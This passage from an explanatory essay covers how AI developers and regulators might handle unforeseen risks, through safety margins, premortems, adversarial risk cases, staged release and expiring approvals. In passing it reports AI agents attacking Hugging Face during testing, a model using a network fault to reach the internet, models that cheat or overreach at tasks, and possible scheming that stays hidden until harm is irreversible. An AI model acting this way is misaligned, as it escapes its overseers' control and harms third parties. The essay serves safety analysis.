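The value for the early Shuttle comes from Hamlin's retrospective risk model, in which the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time. The figure for nuclear reactors is similar, but the evidence is weaker. The Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors worldwide had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents with core melting, about four times as many as predicted. But with only three accidents, the true ratio could easily be from just under 1 to about 12. The prediction was also for American reactors, and two of the accidents happened elsewhere.

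### Does a margin for rockets suit AI?

Multiplying the known risk can give the wrong answer even for rockets. Benjamin and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that a repair often protects against more than the hazard that prompted it. After foam damage destroyed Columbia, astronauts began checking the Shuttle's surface in orbit, which would also reveal damage from meteoroids. They concede that a narrow repair has no such benefit. If half of the agent's 0.5% known risk came from one code library, and the company blocked only that library, the formula would cut the estimated total from 2.5% to 1.25%, even though the repair would have removed only 0.25 percentage points.

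The formula can also penalise a thorough team, because a team that finds more risk has a larger figure to multiply. Benjamin and colleagues partly deal with this by limiting their ratios to systems that have had a full risk assessment whose results are consistent with the record of similar systems. AI developers have no comparable record. Benjamin and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the data come from spaceflight.

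A coding agent might finish 125 tasks in a morning, but they would test it less thoroughly than 125 flights test a rocket. Its supplier may replace the model before anyone has learned much from its failures. The agent may also face an outsider looking for the conditions in which it fails, which rockets usually do not. Even established technologies can differ in how well people can judge their safety. Downer (2016), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that people can "know" jetliners but not reactors. If so, a ratio taken from one would be a poor guide to the other.

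These are good reasons to distrust any particular value of m for AI, but not to leave the margin out. Leaving it out amounts to setting m to 0, which the NASA-funded guidelines reserve for systems with a long record. A company could calculate the result with m at 1, 4 and 9 and see whether its decision changes.

Developers can also leave a margin between what a model can do and what it would need to do to cause serious harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) accepts that testers will miss some ways of causing harm, and that people may later make a model more capable by combining it with other software. It therefore suggests testing the model on easier versions of a dangerous task. A model that cannot find a flaw in a small practice program is further from carrying out a real cyberattack than one that fails only at the last step of the attack. This margin shrinks as models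 improve.

MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* is more pessimistic, arguing that any list of worrying scenarios will be incomplete in ways that could be fatal, because advanced AI may produce outcomes that nobody could have expected. MIRI, the institute where Soares works, wants developers to estimate the total risk of an approach and halt it if the risk exceeds the expected benefits. Developers would still have to estimate the risk from unlisted hazards, and MIRI's own argument suggests that this estimate will be very uncertain.

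### Asking somebody to explain the failure

In a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed. Each member writes down why, and they compare their answers. Nobody has to predict failure, so people can raise doubts without seeming disloyal.

The idea draws on an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They asked people to explain events presented as either certain or only possible. People gave fuller explanations of the certain events, with more reasons that described specific incidents. Certainty seemed to matter more than whether the event was in the past or the future. This supports telling a team "the agent leaked the records" instead of asking whether it could leak them. But a longer explanation may still leave out the cause that matters.

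The team may also write a good explanation and then ignore it, as the students did with the worst cases for their assignments. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that a competent third party write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and that regulators read it alongside the developer's safety case, "effectively putting advanced AI systems 'on trial'". The two sides would answer each other several times and meet in person, as experts do at the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, before the regulator decides.

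A trial that weighs a safety case against a risk case is fair only if both sides can prepare properly. Clymer and colleagues want experts to put at least as much effort into the risk case as into the safety case, and suggest that regulators fund organisations to write risk cases. These organisations would also need access to the system, which the reviewers who wrote counter-cases against DeepMind's argument mostly lacked.

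The judge also needs a standard, or they may favor the more vivid story. Clymer and colleagues give an example threshold of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a set period, and would set lower thresholds for worse catastrophes.

### A failure with no single cause

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, applies the same backward reasoning to the whole of society in his essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026). He imagines that the arrival of very capable AI has gone badly for the United States or humanity, and asks what could have caused it. He considers catastrophic misuse, loss of control of AI, a few people seizing power, and a shift in world power towards authoritarian countries. He adds a fifth category, the "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine.

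In his example, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it. Their opposition slows datacentre construction, so companies keep scarce computing power for their richest customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government bars the public from new models, and development continues in secret. China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first.

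A team that assessed each of these events separately might call them all tolerable. The danger comes from their combination, which a list of separate hazards can easily omit. Barak guesses that if things go badly, it will be in this way, so he gives his catch-all category more weight than any of the named ones, while the students with the car's fault tree gave theirs too little. But the category is so broad that almost any disaster would fit it, and it does not identify which combination to watch for.

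The essay is more useful on how precautions can conflict. Restricting access to advanced models may prevent some misuse, but it also gives more power to the few who still have access. Someone whose risk case covered only misuse could recommend a restriction without noticing this drawback.

### Limiting the damage

A company can also prepare for a hazard without knowing what it is. Suppose that once in every 10,000 tasks, for reasons nobody has thought of, the agent leaks a customer's records. The company starts with ten customers, who each give it 50 tasks a day. In four weeks the agent does 14,000 tasks, so there is about a 75% chance that it leaks records at least once. If staff notice the leak and withdraw the agent within two days, it will probably have harmed only one customer. If the company had released the agent to 1,000 customers at once, there would have been about five leaks a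 day, or ten in two days.

The trial has to last long enough to reveal a fault. In two days with ten customers, the chance of a leak from a faulty agent would be only about 10%, so the company might see no leak and release the agent to everybody.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use a model that could work on a task for a long time. The staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It could respond this way without having predicted the failures, but only because staff noticed them.

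The first stage may need to begin well before release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment.

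An expiry date on approval limits how long people can rely on a safety argument that may no longer hold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that an AI system's risks change with further training, the software around it and where people use it. Clymer and colleagues would approve a system only for a fixed period, with a new assessment before any extension, so approval would lapse even if nobody acted to revoke it. They also want outside auditors to monitor the system continuously and regulators to revoke approval if evidence invalidates the safety case.

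### When the damage comes too soon or too late

These measures work only if people can notice the problem and stop it before it does serious harm. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. That ability would not have saved the customers' records in the story about the installation notes, because nobody would have thought to give the order until the next morning, and stopping the agent then would not have brought the records back.

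Some failures, such as backdoors in code, can stay hidden until the trial is over. An outsider who sees little profit in attacking ten customers may also wait until there are a thousand before publishing the malicious library. The trial would then go well, which would encourage the company to expand.

Withdrawal can also become harder over time. Even if nobody else has a copy of the model, a hospital or bank that depends on the agent may suffer if the company suddenly withdraws it. The company could require customers to prove every few months that they can work without it.

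Barak defends gradual public release partly because secrecy has its own dangers. If only AI companies and security agencies used the best models, he argues, they could miss failures that millions of users and independent researchers would have found. He also thinks current models fail in limited ways. They may cheat at a task or go too far to complete it, but they do not usually pretend to do it while pursuing an unrelated goal. He expects careful monitoring throughout training to give some warning if more dangerous behaviour emerges.

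The case for gradual release depends heavily on that expectation. The expectation is reasonable for failures that appear in mild forms first, such as an agent that makes small departures from its instructions before large ones. But gradual release gives no protection from a model that behaves well until it can do irreversible harm, and Barak accepts that such scheming could emerge as models improve.

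### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list is not treated as complete, since signatories must also follow a process for identifying other risks. The Code also calls for a safety margin to allow for uncertainty in the assessment, but developers decide how large it should be.

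Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise a report sooner if further training changes what the model can do, or if new connections to other software increase the risk. This commitment is weaker than an expiry date, because OpenAI may decide that a report needs no update.

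OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses the EU's rules and California's law on frontier AI, applies to released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so an assessment that began at release would have come too late.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

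OpenAI's guidelines for AI training safety include a kind of internal risk case. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account in the Chinese financial press, someone who did not write the safety case looks for gaps in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

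A colleague can find gaps that an outsider would miss, but the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI would give auditors enough access to check the case, which could help. The guidelines also call for monitors that reliably catch *known* types of misbehaviour, but these might miss a type that nobody has listed.

The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* that the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. The reviews OpenAI described in November also cover those later stages. Neither document is law, and OpenAI can change both.

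OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them used a network fault to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October with stricter controls. Three weeks later, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in its internal systems. They found these even though the company had just spent weeks looking for faults of this kind, with an incident to guide it.

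Such a pause puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals carry on. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited this disadvantage on 30 November when it called for limits across the industry. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027. Common rules would make it easier for a company to stop because of a danger it cannot yet describe, provided its competitors had to stop too.
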